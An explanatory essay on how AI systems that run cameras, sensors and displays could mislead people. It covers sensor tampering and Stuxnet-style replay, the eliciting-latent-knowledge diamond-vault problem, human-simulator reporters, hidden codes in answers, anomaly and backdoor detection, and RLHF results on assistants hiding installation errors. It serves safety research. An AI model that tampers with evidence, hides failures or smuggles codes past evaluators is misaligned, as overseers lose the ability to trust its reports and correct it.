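# How an AI system could mislead people about what is real: control of cameras, sensors, recordings and displays

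## What it means for an AI system to control what a person sees

People learn about most events through cameras, instruments, recordings and screens. AI systems now run a growing share of this equipment. They choose which doorbell camera clips trigger a notification, flag odd readings in factory data, describe photographs to blind users and summarize a day of footage in a paragraph. Such a system can give its user a false impression of the world, and the user may have no way to find out. Researchers in AI safety, computer security, media forensics and the psychology of perception have each worked on parts of this problem, mostly under different names.

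Suppose the manager of a chemical plant never goes there and knows the site through twelve cameras, a set of gauges and an AI advisor. The advisor decides which cameras appear on her screens, keeps the recordings and writes a summary every evening. She is its principal, the person it acts for and reports to. If a storage tank begins to leak one night, whether she finds out depends on the channel, which is everything between the tank and her belief about it: the sensor, the recording, its storage and processing, the display and the commentary.

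The manager is hypothetical, but parts of her system are already on the market. Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home camera features* describes a household version, in which an AI model captions what the cameras recorded and sends a "Home Brief" each evening, so users can learn what happened without opening every clip. For industry, CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with eight partner agencies, describes where AI is or could be used in a plant. Small predictive models run inside the controllers for pumps and valves. Other models monitor supervisory data and alert operators. Language models typically run higher up, in the business network, sometimes on data exported from the plant floor. An advisor confined to the business network could misdescribe the tank but could not change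 the gauge reading. The manager's advisor could do more, because it also controls the screens and keeps the recordings.

### From the tank to the manager's belief

Even when every device works correctly, the scene in front of it can be staged. A crew that knows where camera 7 points can park a truck in front of the puddle, and an advisor that also schedules work on site could send the truck. Weapons inspectors have long dealt with staged scenes. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) lists short-notice visits among their countermeasures, which give a state less time to clear away the signs of a violation.

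The sensor comes next, and it can fail without anyone tampering with it. Ice crystals blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447, the speed readings became unreliable, and the crew lost control of the aircraft. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, treat control as a loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and they cite the crash because the failure of only some of the sensors caused the whole loop to fail. Readings can also be too coarse or too late to be useful. Sensor tampering makes a camera or instrument report something other than the state of the world it should measure, as when someone puts a heat lamp beside a thermometer. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) deals with measurements that are reliable as long as nothing interferes with them, but that might become unreliable if a capable AI system interfered.

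Once a signal leaves the sensor, it is data that software can replace with other data. The best-known case is Stuxnet, malware aimed at Iran's uranium enrichment facility at Natanz. Langner (2013) analyzed the code in *To Kill a Centrifuge* and found that an early version took over the industrial controllers that handle valves and pressure sensors, each responsible for up to 984 centrifuges. It cut the legitimate program off from the real electrical signals, recorded 21 seconds of sensor values and replayed them in a loop during the attack, so the control room saw normal operation. Stuxnet is not known to have involved AI, and Langner could establish the attackers' intentions from the code but not how many controllers they had infected. The same method would work at the plant with little change, because last Tuesday's quiet footage of the tank would look like tonight's if it had a new time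 stamp.

Someone can also tamper with stored recordings by deleting an hour of footage or inserting a clip of something that never happened. A false clip in the archive may do more damage than one on a live screen, because the manager checks the archive when she has doubts.

Processing identifies what sensor signals represent. In 2018 an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg. As Chin and colleagues recount, its software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but failed to classify her as a pedestrian. In the plant, if a threshold were set slightly too high, the software would classify the tank's falling pressure as ordinary noise.

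If the manager has twelve cameras but only four screens, something has to decide which pictures she sees. The advisor can hide the leak from her while showing only real, live pictures. Choosing what to show is an ordinary product feature. Google's *Your smart home is getting smarter, with help from Gemini* promises a camera AI that will "surface what's most important", which is convenient as long as the software selects what the householder would consider important.

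A display can also add things to what a person sees. Rosenberg (2026), in *AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation*, considers headsets that blend virtual objects into the wearer's view of a real room or street. His argument builds on distal attribution, the brain's habit of assigning a sensation to its outside cause. A hiker whose walking stick sinks into mud feels soft ground ahead, although only the stick touches the hand. Rosenberg argues that the same habit makes virtual objects seem real when they behave consistently, and that consistency matters more than picture quality. Early experiments found that a lag of as little as 70 milliseconds between sight, sound and touch could break the effect. A crude object that stays put as the wearer moves may therefore pass as part of the room. Headsets could also show two people on the same pavement different things,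 chosen for each of them.

An AI system can describe a video wrongly even when the video itself is accurate. Hindustan Times' *Are Those Brake Lights or a House on Fire?* describes how Kristi Buckley, a federal contractor in Houston, got an alert at work from her security camera that the neighbour's house was on fire. When she played the video, she saw a car's brake lights. Android Authority's *Google Home's latest feature might be in need of an exorcism* (2025) reports that some early users of Google's daily brief complained that it mentioned people who were not there. Omissions are harder to notice. When William Dickey, in Maine, stared into his camera wearing a mask of the horror-film clown Pennywise, the alert correctly described a person standing on the porch and looking around but left out the mask, which is the detail a householder would have wanted to know.

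What the manager believes depends on how often she checks the summary against its sources. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) cites a finding that fewer than 1% of people who get an AI-written summary from Google's search engine click through to check its source. A manager running a chemical plant might check more often, because more is at stake than in a web search. The blind and low-vision people interviewed in *More Than Just Access* (2026) use generative AI to read documents and describe images, and generally have no independent way to verify the results. They still assess the output; one participant described weighing each answer against personal judgment before using it for work. But that judgment depends on what the person already knows, so it is weakest in unfamiliar situations, where the person needs it most.

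### Who or what bends the picture

If the evening summary reads "tank farm normal" while the tank is leaking, somebody may have arranged it. A contractor hiding a botched repair, or an intruder who had broken into the advisor, could instruct it to leave the tank out. CISA warns that attackers can manipulate an AI system's data, models or software to produce wrong results or get around safety measures, and mentions prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the model will read. Rosenberg worries about companies and governments that direct the system from the start. In all of these cases a person has a motive, and an investigator can ask who gained.

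Training could produce the same line without anyone intending it. Many AI systems go through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare a model's outputs, developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings, and then they adjust the original model so that its outputs score higher with the reward model. But a rating can reflect only what the rater notices. For example, Google puts thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each description of a camera event. Whether or not Google trains on these ratings, a user who taps thumbs-up without opening the clip has rated only the sentence, and a fluent wrong sentence may do as well as a correct one. If managers prefer quiet days to alarming ones and never hear about the leaks a summary skipped, training on their ratings would reward skipping leaks. A well-known thought experiment about a camera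 guarding a diamond in a vault describes an extreme version of this problem. How often real systems learn such behaviour is a question for experiments, but a reward that depends on appearances is enough to create the incentive.

Or the advisor may just be wrong. Language models can make up plausible but false answers, which CISA's guidance calls hallucinations. The guidance concludes that these models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in a plant.

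The manager sees the same three words on her screen in every case. Over months the patterns might differ. Plain mistakes tend to include both phantom fires and missed ones, while a distortion that serves somebody or earns reward will lean towards good news. But such a lean proves little by itself. Chin and colleagues describe a bus company that keeps undercounting elderly passengers, with no intent to deceive, because it reviews its routes using only data from its timetable app. The mistakes that come to light are also an unrepresentative sample, because a missed event gives the owner no reason to check, as a false alarm did for Buckley.

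Checking the footage can sometimes help distinguish a mistaken summary from a deliberately false one. A mistake in the summary leaves the footage intact, so a person can find the error by watching it. Someone who deliberately falsifies the summary will want the footage to match. Training could also encourage a system to make the footage match its report, if raters give it a lower score whenever the two conflict and the system can alter the footage.

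### Evidence and argument

An advisor that tried to persuade the manager not to worry about the tank would have to give her reasons, such as that the tank is new and the last inspection found nothing. She could dispute them, ask an engineer, or look at camera 7. A system that controls what she sees supplies the evidence itself and leaves her to draw the conclusion, which she may do without any error in reasoning.

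Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how. The chance of a leak given a normal display is

P(leak | normal) = P(normal | leak) × P(leak) / P(normal).

Suppose the tank leaks on 2% of days. An unmanipulated display misses one leak in ten and raises a false alarm on 1% of the days without a leak. Over 10,000 days, the display looks normal on 20 of the 200 days with a leak and on 9,702 of the 9,800 days without one. When the manager sees a normal display, she should therefore estimate the chance of a leak at 20 in 9,722, or about 0.2%. This is a tenth of the initial 2%, so she is right to feel reassured.

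Suppose the advisor instead shows a normal display on 99% of all days, whether or not there is a leak. The display then looks normal on 198 leak days and, as before, on 9,702 others. The true chance of a leak behind a normal display is 198 in 9,900, or the 2% she started with, so she learns nothing about leaks from the display. If she still assumes the display is honest, she will calculate 0.2%, which is ten times too low even though her arithmetic is correct. Thinking harder about the picture does not help, because her mistake is in her assumption about where it comes from. A manager who allowed a one in ten chance that the advisor behaves this way would estimate about 0.4%.

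An extra instrument helps only if its reading can differ from the display's. If a separate gauge had the same error rates as the display but failed independently of it, the chance of a leak when both look normal would fall from 0.2% to about 0.02%. If the advisor feeds both from one source, the gauge adds no information and the chance stays at 0.2%.

Argument and evidence can mix. A lawyer who cites only the helpful documents is arguing and selecting at once, and an AI summary routinely does both. *Position* (2026) contrasts the older habit of comparing several search results with reading one synthesised answer, where the reader doesn't see how the sources were found, judged and combined. The reader may still feel they understand the subject while losing the ability to audit the answer. If the manager can get the underlying material by a route the advisor does not control, she can catch and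 dispute a misleading summary. Otherwise, she has to rely on the advisor for both the summary and the material she would check it against.

### Tools for judging a recording

A person who doubts a single recording has some technical help, such as a detector, which is software that estimates from a file's content whether someone generated or altered it. Generated video is made wholly or in part by an AI model, and a deepfake is generated or altered media that passes for a real recording. In *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) say that deepfakes are becoming easier to make.

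Researchers often grade detectors by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that the detector ranks a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real item. Guessing gives 50% and perfect sorting gives 100%. AUROC doesn't measure how likely an alarm is to be correct, which depends on the threshold the user sets and, by Bayes' rule, on how common fakes are. If 10 clips in 10,000 are fake, and a detector flags 90% of the fakes and 10% of the real clips, it flags 9 fakes and 999 real clips, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are correct.

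Other tools attach or keep information about a file:

- Provenance is a signed record of where a file came from and how people edited it, as in the industry standard C2PA.
- A watermark is information embedded in the picture or sound itself, often too faint for people to notice.
- A fingerprint is an identifier that software computes from the content and compares with a database of known items.

Young and colleagues acknowledge that none of these methods is foolproof. They stress that valid provenance does not prove that content is true, because it is only as trustworthy as the signer. If the plant's advisor controls the signing of the footage, the manager can conclude from a valid signature only that the advisor signed it.

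### When every check runs through the same system

So what can a person check if every means of checking passes through the same system?

People who deal with this problem professionally try to avoid depending entirely on information that another party controls. CISA's guidance recommends training plant staff to check an AI system's output against vibration and temperature sensors, voltage readings, other sensors and their own senses. It also favours sending data out of the plant network to the AI over giving the AI lasting access to the network, which also limits what the AI could falsify. Arms inspectors, who work on sites run by governments they do not trust, fit tamper-indicating devices to their own cameras, authenticate the data, test instruments against calibration materials and choose at random what to inspect.

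All of these precautions keep part of the channel outside the other party's control, which someone has to pay for and maintain. The manager could telephone the night shift, but the night shift may be looking at the same screens. CISA warns that staff who rely on an AI system can miss safety-critical information when the system misses it, and can lose the skills to run equipment without it. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) describes a similar risk to whole societies, that checking a claim by its source may stop working or become easy to game as AI agents produce and process more of what people read.

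Often the manager cannot check what happened without relying on the system, because the event is over, the site is out of reach or only the system can read the data. The manager can still check whether the cameras and gauges agree with one another, but a system that controls all of them may be able to make them agree.

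## Arguments that a trained system may report what looks true instead of what it knows

A manager who cannot check the tank without the advisor can still ask the advisor about it. A system that runs the cameras and predicts their pictures may have worked out that a picture is false, and an honest answer would then help her more than another camera. Researchers call the problem of training a system to give such answers eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set out the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety. Their example is a vault containing a diamond.

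### The vault and the screen

The vault has many sensors and moving parts that can stop a burglar, but only in combinations too complicated for its owner to work out. An AI system operates them, and the owner watches the room through a camera.

The core of the system is a model that takes recent footage and a proposed sequence of actions and predicts what the camera would record next. People judge whether samples of this predicted footage look good, and a reward model learns to predict their judgements. A planner then searches through many action sequences and carries out the one whose predicted footage the reward model scores highest. People don't need to understand the actions, as long as they can recognize a diamond on a pedestal.

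Suppose a burglar is on the way and the planner is comparing two sequences of actions. One locks the burglar out, and the other puts a screen showing a picture of the diamond in front of the camera while the burglar leaves with the real one. The footage looks the same in both cases, so nothing in the procedure favours the lock. If the lock holds 95% of the time and the screen fools the camera 99% of the time, the planner will choose the screen. Later mathematical work classes this as deceptive inflation, which means making results look better to the evaluator than they are.

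The owner could install more cameras, perhaps watching one another. Christiano and colleagues think this is sensible but don't want to depend on it. A capable enough planner might defeat any given set of sensors, and they consider it dangerous to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI. They would rather use information the predictor has already computed. If the screen is going to rip an hour later, a predictor that correctly forecasts the rip must have accounted for the screen, so the information that the camera is no longer showing the room is somewhere in its computation. The predictor "knows" about the screen in this sense, which doesn't depend on whether software has a mind.

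But a system can predict sensor data well without knowing what really happened. *Is ELK enough?* describes a plan that feeds every sensor the data it would have received if the system had done nothing. To predict those data, the system only has to work out what an undisturbed vault looks like. It might never compute where the real diamond went, and then even an honest report of its internal state would be that the diamond is in the vault.

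### Two reporters with the same score

Developers could use the predictor's knowledge by attaching a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions in ordinary language. They can train the reporter only on questions whose answers they know, which come from cases where a weak AI operates the vault and any tampering is so clumsy that a person watching can see what happened. They would then hope that the reporter still answers correctly when the plans are too clever for people to follow.

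Training might produce an honest reporter, which Christiano and colleagues call a direct translator. It finds whatever in the predictor's computation stands for the diamond and puts that into words. For example, if the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the reporter finds the points the diamond occupies and checks whether they are inside the vault. But training might instead produce a human simulator, which works out what a person watching the predicted footage would conclude and reports that conclusion.

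In case x, the true answer is y(x), and a person who watched the footage would answer h(x). If the predictor has the facts right, the honest reporter outputs y(x) and the human simulator outputs h(x). The training labels come from people, so they are also h(x). In every training case the person is right, so y(x) = h(x) and both reporters get a perfect score. More data of the same kind won't separate the reporters, since they differ only where y(x) ≠ h(x). The developers left those cases out because nobody could label them.

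| What happened | What the camera shows | Human simulator: "Is the diamond there?" | Honest reporter: "Is the diamond there?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stayed on its pedestal | A diamond on a pedestal | Yes | Yes |
| A burglar took it behind a screen | A diamond on a pedestal | Yes | No |

Errors in the labels make training favour the simulator over the honest reporter. Suppose people label 1,000 cases and get five wrong in a predictable way, because they always misread a certain reflection. The honest reporter matches 995 of the labels, while the simulator can match all 1,000.

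With perfect labels, the outcome depends on which reporter the training process finds first or favours, and opinions differ on which that would be. Christiano and colleagues grant that translating the predictor's knowledge may be the most natural way for a reporter to answer, since the predictor already represents what is happening in the scene. But they worry that an honest reporter could be more complex than a human simulator. A human simulator needs a model of how people interpret footage, and that model doesn't get bigger when the predictor does. An honest reporter needs a mapping from the predictor's concepts to human ones. This mapping is short if the predictor represents the room as a set of objects, but it could be very long if the predictor represents the room as atoms, or in terms for which people have no words. Training that favours simple solutions would then favour the simulator.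 The argument does not establish how likely this is for any real model.

Christiano and colleagues assess training methods through a game in which a "builder" proposes a method and a "breaker" looks for any conceivable case where it fails. One such case is enough to reject the method, even if it is unlikely. They chose this standard because they fear that a method that works on systems of roughly human ability could fail soon after systems pass that level, with little warning. A counterexample therefore shows that a method could fail, but doesn't show how often it would.

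### Proposed fixes and their counterexamples

One early proposal is to penalize reporters that draw on the late stages of the predictor's computation. An honest reporter can answer as soon as the predictor has worked out that the burglar takes the diamond, while a human simulator has to wait for the finished footage, in case it contains a clue such as the ripped screen. The counterexample is a careful burglar who rigs the camera first and steals the diamond only if nobody can detect the theft. Once the camera is rigged, the owner is certain to believe the diamond is safe, but whether the burglar will take it is still undecided. A reporter can therefore answer early and avoid the penalty by reporting what the owner will believe.

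In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center invited the public to propose better solutions. Its *ELK prize results* reports that it received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000 in 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each. To win a prize, a proposal had to overcome the counterexamples the center had listed by then, which is much easier than solving the problem. The center then described further counterexamples to the main families of proposals, including those that won prizes. It also found that most entries explored ideas it had already considered.

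Some entrants proposed rewarding answers that vary with the predictor's internal state. In the two worlds of the table, the footage is the same, so the simulator has to give the same answer in both, while the honest reporter's answers differ. The reward would therefore seem to favour honesty. But a reporter could earn it by using the internal state as a source of random numbers. If people think that one clean-looking clip in fifty hides a theft, the reporter could answer "no" for a random one in fifty of those clips. Its answers would then vary as much as people expect the truth to vary, without being any more accurate about which diamonds are gone.

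A random answer is not much use to anyone, so other entrants proposed rewarding a reporter when its answers help a second AI system with some task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state. But the reporter can help the second system by passing it a code. For example, the choice between two phrasings of "the diamond is safe" that mean the same to the owner can carry one bit of information. Developers can block this by allowing only "yes" and "no" and by checking that the answers are consistent with one another. The reporter could still hide a code in its answers to questions that the footage doesn't settle, such as the center's extreme example of what is happening on the dark side of the moon. Developers can leave out such remote questions, but wherever tampering is possible, the footage also doesn't settle whether it happened, so the reporter could hide the code in its answer to that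 question. The center considered this way of hiding a code a substantial extra assumption and gave prizes to proposals that only this harder counterexample defeated.

Sam Marks won a prize for proposing that the reporter's answers should be continuous, meaning that they should change little when the world changes little. Suppose that in a series of thefts the screen goes up in one second the first time and in half the previous time at each later theft, and that the tenth screen, which takes about two milliseconds, is the first to go up entirely between two frames. The ninth and tenth thefts are almost the same, so an honest reporter describes them in almost the same way. A human simulator reports a missing diamond in the first nine thefts and reports that all is well in the tenth. Penalizing such jumps would catch it, provided that someone can measure how much the world has changed between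 two cases.

The obvious way to measure how much a situation has changed is the distance between the predictor's internal states, but this can mislead. If the predictor stores its picture of the world as sentences, inserting the word "not" barely changes what is stored, even though it describes a very different situation in the vault. The honest reporter would then be the one whose answers change abruptly. Physics causes difficulties too, since a slight difference in a ball's momentum can put it in quite a different place a few seconds later. The center had not found a definition of continuity that avoids these problems.

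A more practical suggestion is to hold back a sensor. The plant manager might install a heat camera by the tank, leave it out of everything the advisor has to predict, and check its readings before she labels the training cases. She would then catch some tampering that the ordinary cameras miss. The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* describes how training could adapt to this. The labels now reflect what a person concludes from all the sensors, so a somewhat larger human simulator that also predicts the hidden readings would match them. The AI might notice the heat camera or infer it from the manager's past behaviour. If unsure, it could assume that the camera exists and work out what it would show. The held-back sensor lets the manager detect and label more kinds of tampering, but the original problem remains for any tampering she still cannot detect.

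She could also ask an AI to design an experiment that would expose any tampering, and treat the scene as suspicious if a short experiment makes something odd appear. But a series of actions can also create the odd appearance from scratch. The Alignment Research Center imagines tampering that takes 10N + 100 steps to carry out and N steps to undo. With N = 10, the AI tampers for 200 steps and an experiment can expose it in 10. With N = 200, it tampers for 2,100 steps and exposing it takes 200. An experiment in an untouched room could fake the signs of tampering in little more than 100 steps, so the test would rate that room as more suspicious than the one where the AI had tampered for 2,100 steps.

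Many of these counterexamples depend on the human simulator being much simpler or faster to run than the honest reporter. If that is false for real systems, several of the proposals might work. Before the contest, Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that a solution exists for the worst case, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year.

### A theorem about feedback

Part of this reasoning was proved as a theorem in June 2026. The proof uses causal influence diagrams, in which arrows show which variables affect which others. The variables include the agent's answer and its reward. A variable is latent if the developers cannot observe it, so their feedback can't depend on it directly. The agent's own model of the variables may be wrong.

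An answer is truthful if it matches the variable's actual value. It is honest if it is the value that the agent's own model makes most probable, given what the agent observes. If a gauge has stuck and the advisor has every reason to trust it, "no leak" is an honest answer and an untrue one. An agent is robustly capable on a set of situations if its answers earn the highest possible expected reward in each of them. ("Situation" here means a probability distribution over the variables, such as quiet nights at the vault or nights with clumsy burglars.)

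Training gives the agent a reward of 1 when its answer D equals the evaluator's best guess E, and 0 otherwise. Suppose E equals the true value Y in every training situation but not in some situation outside training. Suppose also that the training method is indifferent, meaning that it could output any agent that is robustly capable in training. The theorem states that the method may then output an agent that reports what the evaluator would believe, which is effectively a human simulator.

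The proof compares two goals:

- Goal A pays 1 if D is the most probable value of Y, given what the agent observes.
- Goal B pays 1 if D = E.

In training the evaluator is always right, so the same answers are best for both goals. An agent that has an accurate model of the world and pursues goal B everywhere earns the highest possible training reward by either standard, so it is robustly capable, and an indifferent method may output it. When the evaluator is wrong, goal B rewards the evaluator's answer and goal A rewards the right one. The agent then gives the wrong answer although its own model assigns the right one a higher probability, so it is dishonest.

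A companion theorem covers evaluators that make mistakes during training. If the agent can learn to predict those mistakes, then every robustly capable agent is dishonest, because matching the mistakes gets more reward. The example of five wrong labels in a thousand is such a case. A more encouraging result is that, under suitable conditions, a sufficiently capable agent with enough information to identify the truth is honest exactly when it is truthful. Rewarding true answers therefore rewards honesty, as long as the evaluator can tell which answers are true.

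The impossibility theorem shows that developers who train a system only on feedback about its behaviour can't be certain that it is honest, even if all their feedback was correct. They may still get an honest system. The theorem doesn't establish how often training produces a human simulator instead, which could be in one run in a million or in nearly all of them.

The theorem assumes that training is indifferent, but real training methods favour some solutions over others. If someone could show that a method favours honest reporters, the theorem would not apply to it. It also doesn't apply if the evaluator is right in every situation that could arise. The proof assumes that the developers and the agent use the same variables, which sets aside the dictionary problem that troubled Christiano and colleagues. This makes the conclusion more worrying, because the guarantee fails even without that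 problem.

Some recent designs try to make training favor facts over opinions. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes converting most training text into statements of the form "this source claimed X" and treating "X is true" as a separate latent variable whose probability the model must estimate. Users would then ask for the probability of X itself, since asking what people say about X would only reproduce their beliefs. The design assumes that "X is true" would keep its intended meaning in areas with few directly observed facts, which experiments would have to confirm. Bengio and colleagues say their design only partly mitigates the ELK problem, because a model could hold beliefs that it cannot put into words.

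*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) trains a language model on a range of levels of oversight, to get answers fit for an ideal evaluator once the model is in use. The Alignment Research Center had considered a similar idea among the prize entries. It objected that a model trained on evaluators of rising quality might learn to imitate an evaluator only slightly better than any in the training data, who would still miss some tampering. If the training data state each evaluator's quality, it is unclear what the model would do when asked for a quality not found in the data. Like the other counterexamples, this describes a possible failure without providing evidence that it occurs.

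### Asking why the diamond appears on camera

The theorem concerns training that depends only on behaviour. Two systems that give identical answers may compute them differently, and developers who can read the systems' internal states could in principle tell the two apart.

One approach is to train a second language model to describe that internal state. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that this describer may reconstruct the original input and infer a plausible answer from it, without reporting anything the first model had worked out. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) reports that, in a controlled test, describers often drew on their own knowledge instead of the other model's internal state. In the vault example, a describer that reconstructed the footage and explained what such footage usually means would be another human simulator.

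Mechanistic anomaly detection, as presented in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, examines the causes of a prediction instead of asking for a description. Developers collect cases where the diamond appears on camera and really is there, and look in the predictor's computation for an explanation of why it predicts the picture of a diamond. In a predictor that simulates physics, the explanation might be that light reflects off a stable arrangement of atoms. For each new plan, they check whether the predicted picture has the same explanation. If a burglar swaps the diamond for a replica between two frames, the picture doesn't change, but the original arrangement of atoms no longer keeps it stable. The developers can then reject the plan without knowing how the trick works.

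The check is applied to the predictor rather than the reporter because the predictor has to treat tampered and untampered cameras differently to forecast the footage correctly. A reporter that is a human simulator reaches all its answers the same way whether or not someone has tampered with the camera, so its own computation might show nothing unusual.

When the center described the method, nobody had a satisfactory definition of "explanation" for this purpose, and the center expected that finding explanations in a large model would be hard even with one. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adds that developers first need a reliable way to divide a network into separate mechanisms. The methods it discusses can show which features are active in a model, but not which mechanisms are active.

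The method may also flag good defences. If the training cases contain no burglaries, the diamond normally stays on camera because nobody tried to take it, so a clever new defence would count as abnormal, just as a screen would. The Alignment Research Center suggests using two sensors, such as the camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. With a real defence, both readings are normal because the diamond is still there. If a burglar rigs the camera and the plate separately, both readings are still normal but lack that shared cause. The center thought this promising but set it aside until it had a better account of explanations.

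There may also be cases where no efficient test can separate real readings from tampered ones. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* compares the problem to testing for prime numbers. If n is prime, then aⁿ − a is divisible by n for every whole number a, which gives a quick test called the Fermat test. But some numbers that aren't prime, called Carmichael numbers, also pass. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. These numbers are rare, so the test is rarely wrong about numbers chosen at random. But someone who searches for a number that passes and also has some property uncommon among primes may well find a Carmichael number. Similarly, a planner that searches for unusual plans with good footage may find one that tampers with the readings. Mathematicians have better tests for primes, but nobody knows whether there is always a better test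 for tampering.

Researchers have tried simple versions of anomaly detection on real models, in some cases using measurement tampering benchmarks. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, trained two small language models to answer correctly when a prompt mentioned one group of names and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it mentioned another. Their detectors learned what the models' internal activity looks like on easy questions with correct answers, then had to flag the faulty rule on harder questions with unfamiliar names. The best average AUROC was 94% on Mistral 7B and 79% on Llama 3.1 8B. On Llama's non-arithmetic tasks, average scores were all below 80% and many were close to guessing. An earlier version with only two names was mostly easier, probably because detectors could pick up the name itself. Johnston and colleagues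 found no detector that worked across all models and tasks, and concluded that the technique was not ready for high-stakes use.

A newer method, described in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026), does much better on a different test. It makes many small random changes to a model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training, and measures how the model's errors change. If the model processes a new case in the same way as a set of trusted examples, its errors on both should rise and fall together. The test was to detect backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that someone trains a model to show when it meets a particular trigger. On language models, the method reached an AUROC of at least 98% across several types of backdoor, including in models altered to disguise their internal activity.

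Lyons Keenan and colleagues used backdoors because researchers have no reliable way to get models that deceive without being made to. A planted backdoor is a separate mechanism that must leave ordinary performance unchanged, and the method exploits that separation. In the vault, nobody plants such a mechanism, and the planner finds the screen by searching. The predictor might forecast the screen's effects with much the same machinery it uses for lamps, doors and diamonds, which would make the screen harder to flag than a backdoor.

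## Mathematical models of when a system gains by shaping what its user sees

In the vault, the planner chooses the screen because its score depends only on the footage. Whether another system would gain from shaping what its user sees depends on what the system is rewarded for, what the user knows about it, and whether their goals match. Three mathematical models vary these conditions. In one, people rate a system's work from an incomplete view. In another, an assistant has exactly the same goals as its user. In the oldest, which comes from economics, the user knows how the system works and reasons perfectly.

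### Ratings from an incomplete view

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study RLHF when the people giving feedback see only part of what happened. An agent passes through a series of states, each with a reward, and the rewards add up to the run's return, G. The agent sees every state, but the person comparing its runs sees only observations, such as a log file, and forms a belief about which states produced them. Her estimate of the return, G_obs, is the average of G over the state sequences she considers possible, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is.

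The better one run looks than the other, the more likely she is to prefer it. Standard RLHF treats her preferences as evidence about G, as if she had seen everything. Lang and colleagues prove that if each state always produces the same observation, RLHF with unlimited comparisons chooses the behaviour with the highest average G_obs instead of the highest average G. A human simulator similarly answers questions with what a person would believe instead of what is true.

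Suppose an AI assistant is installing software and can send error messages where the user never looks. A success is worth +1 and a failure −1. When the user sees no errors in the log, she thinks there is an 80% chance that the installation worked. A hidden failure then scores 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6, while a visible one scores −1. More suspicion alone wouldn't remove the incentive to hide failures. Even if she thought the chance of success was only 10%, a hidden failure would score −0.8, which is still higher than −1. To remove the incentive, she has to score a hidden failure lower than a visible one and suspect it often enough.

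Lang and colleagues analyse a version with such a penalty. The assistant gets a reward of 1 for installing graphics drivers. It may then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on graphics chips, for a further reward of 10 if it succeeds, −5 if it fails, and −5 − r if it fails and hides the error. A successful installation always appears in the log, so if the log doesn't mention CUDA, the assistant either never tried to install it or failed and hid the error. If CUDA is worth attempting, the assistant gains by hiding a failure whenever the probability the user assigns to a hidden error, given such a log, is below 5/(5 + r).

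With r = 5, that threshold is 50%. Suppose the user's suspicion is 20% and CUDA works half the time. An assistant that logs everything has an average return of 3.5, and the user estimates it correctly. An assistant that hides its errors has an average return of only 1, but the user estimates it at 5, so RLHF trains the assistant to hide errors. In small simulations of this example, the trained agent switched behaviour exactly at the threshold given by the formula.

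The overestimation error of a run is G_obs − G if the run looks better than it is, and zero otherwise. In the example, hiding errors produces an average overestimation of 4. The underestimation error is G − G_obs if the run looks worse than it is, and zero otherwise. Lang and colleagues use these errors to define two kinds of bad behaviour, both relative to the behaviour that is truly best:

- Deceptive inflation raises the average overestimation error and makes the results look better.
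- Overjustification lowers the average underestimation error and makes the true return worse.

Overjustification is easiest to see with a very suspicious user. Suppose installing CUDA works only 10% of the time, r = 1, and she is 90% sure that a log that doesn't mention CUDA hides an error. The assistant should install the drivers and stop, for a return of 1, but she would estimate that run's return at −4.4. Attempting CUDA with full logging has an average return of −2.5, which she estimates correctly. RLHF therefore trains the assistant to make the attempt, which will probably fail but leaves her nothing to suspect. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends a whole hour with an adviser proving that last week's work got done, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

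Their main theorem is that if RLHF chooses a behaviour that isn't truly best, and the best behaviour isn't among those RLHF would have accepted, then the chosen behaviour shows deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof uses the fact that in every run, the overestimation error minus the underestimation error equals G_obs − G. Averaged over many runs, this difference is the gap between how good a behaviour looks and how good it is. The chosen behaviour looks better than the best one but is worse, so its gap is larger. A larger gap requires more overestimation, less underestimation or both. The result extends to direct preference optimization, a common training method without a separate reward model.

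The theorem describes what goes wrong when RLHF selects a poor behaviour, but not how often this happens. Other researchers have found similar behaviour in experiments on language models. Overestimation is not a fault by itself, because even the best available behaviour can look better than it is.

A cleverer rater cannot always prevent the problem. Suppose a plant's advisor can leave a cracked pipe alone, paint over the crack, or repair the pipe properly, which is best but occasionally leaves the crack visible. On camera, a painted pipe looks the same as a repaired pipe with no visible crack, so the manager must give them the same rating. If she rates that picture above a visible crack, the advisor does best by painting, which produces the picture every time. If she rates it below, the advisor does best by leaving the pipe alone. No rating of the two pictures makes the advisor choose the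 repair. Lang and colleagues prove this with an abstract example of the same form.

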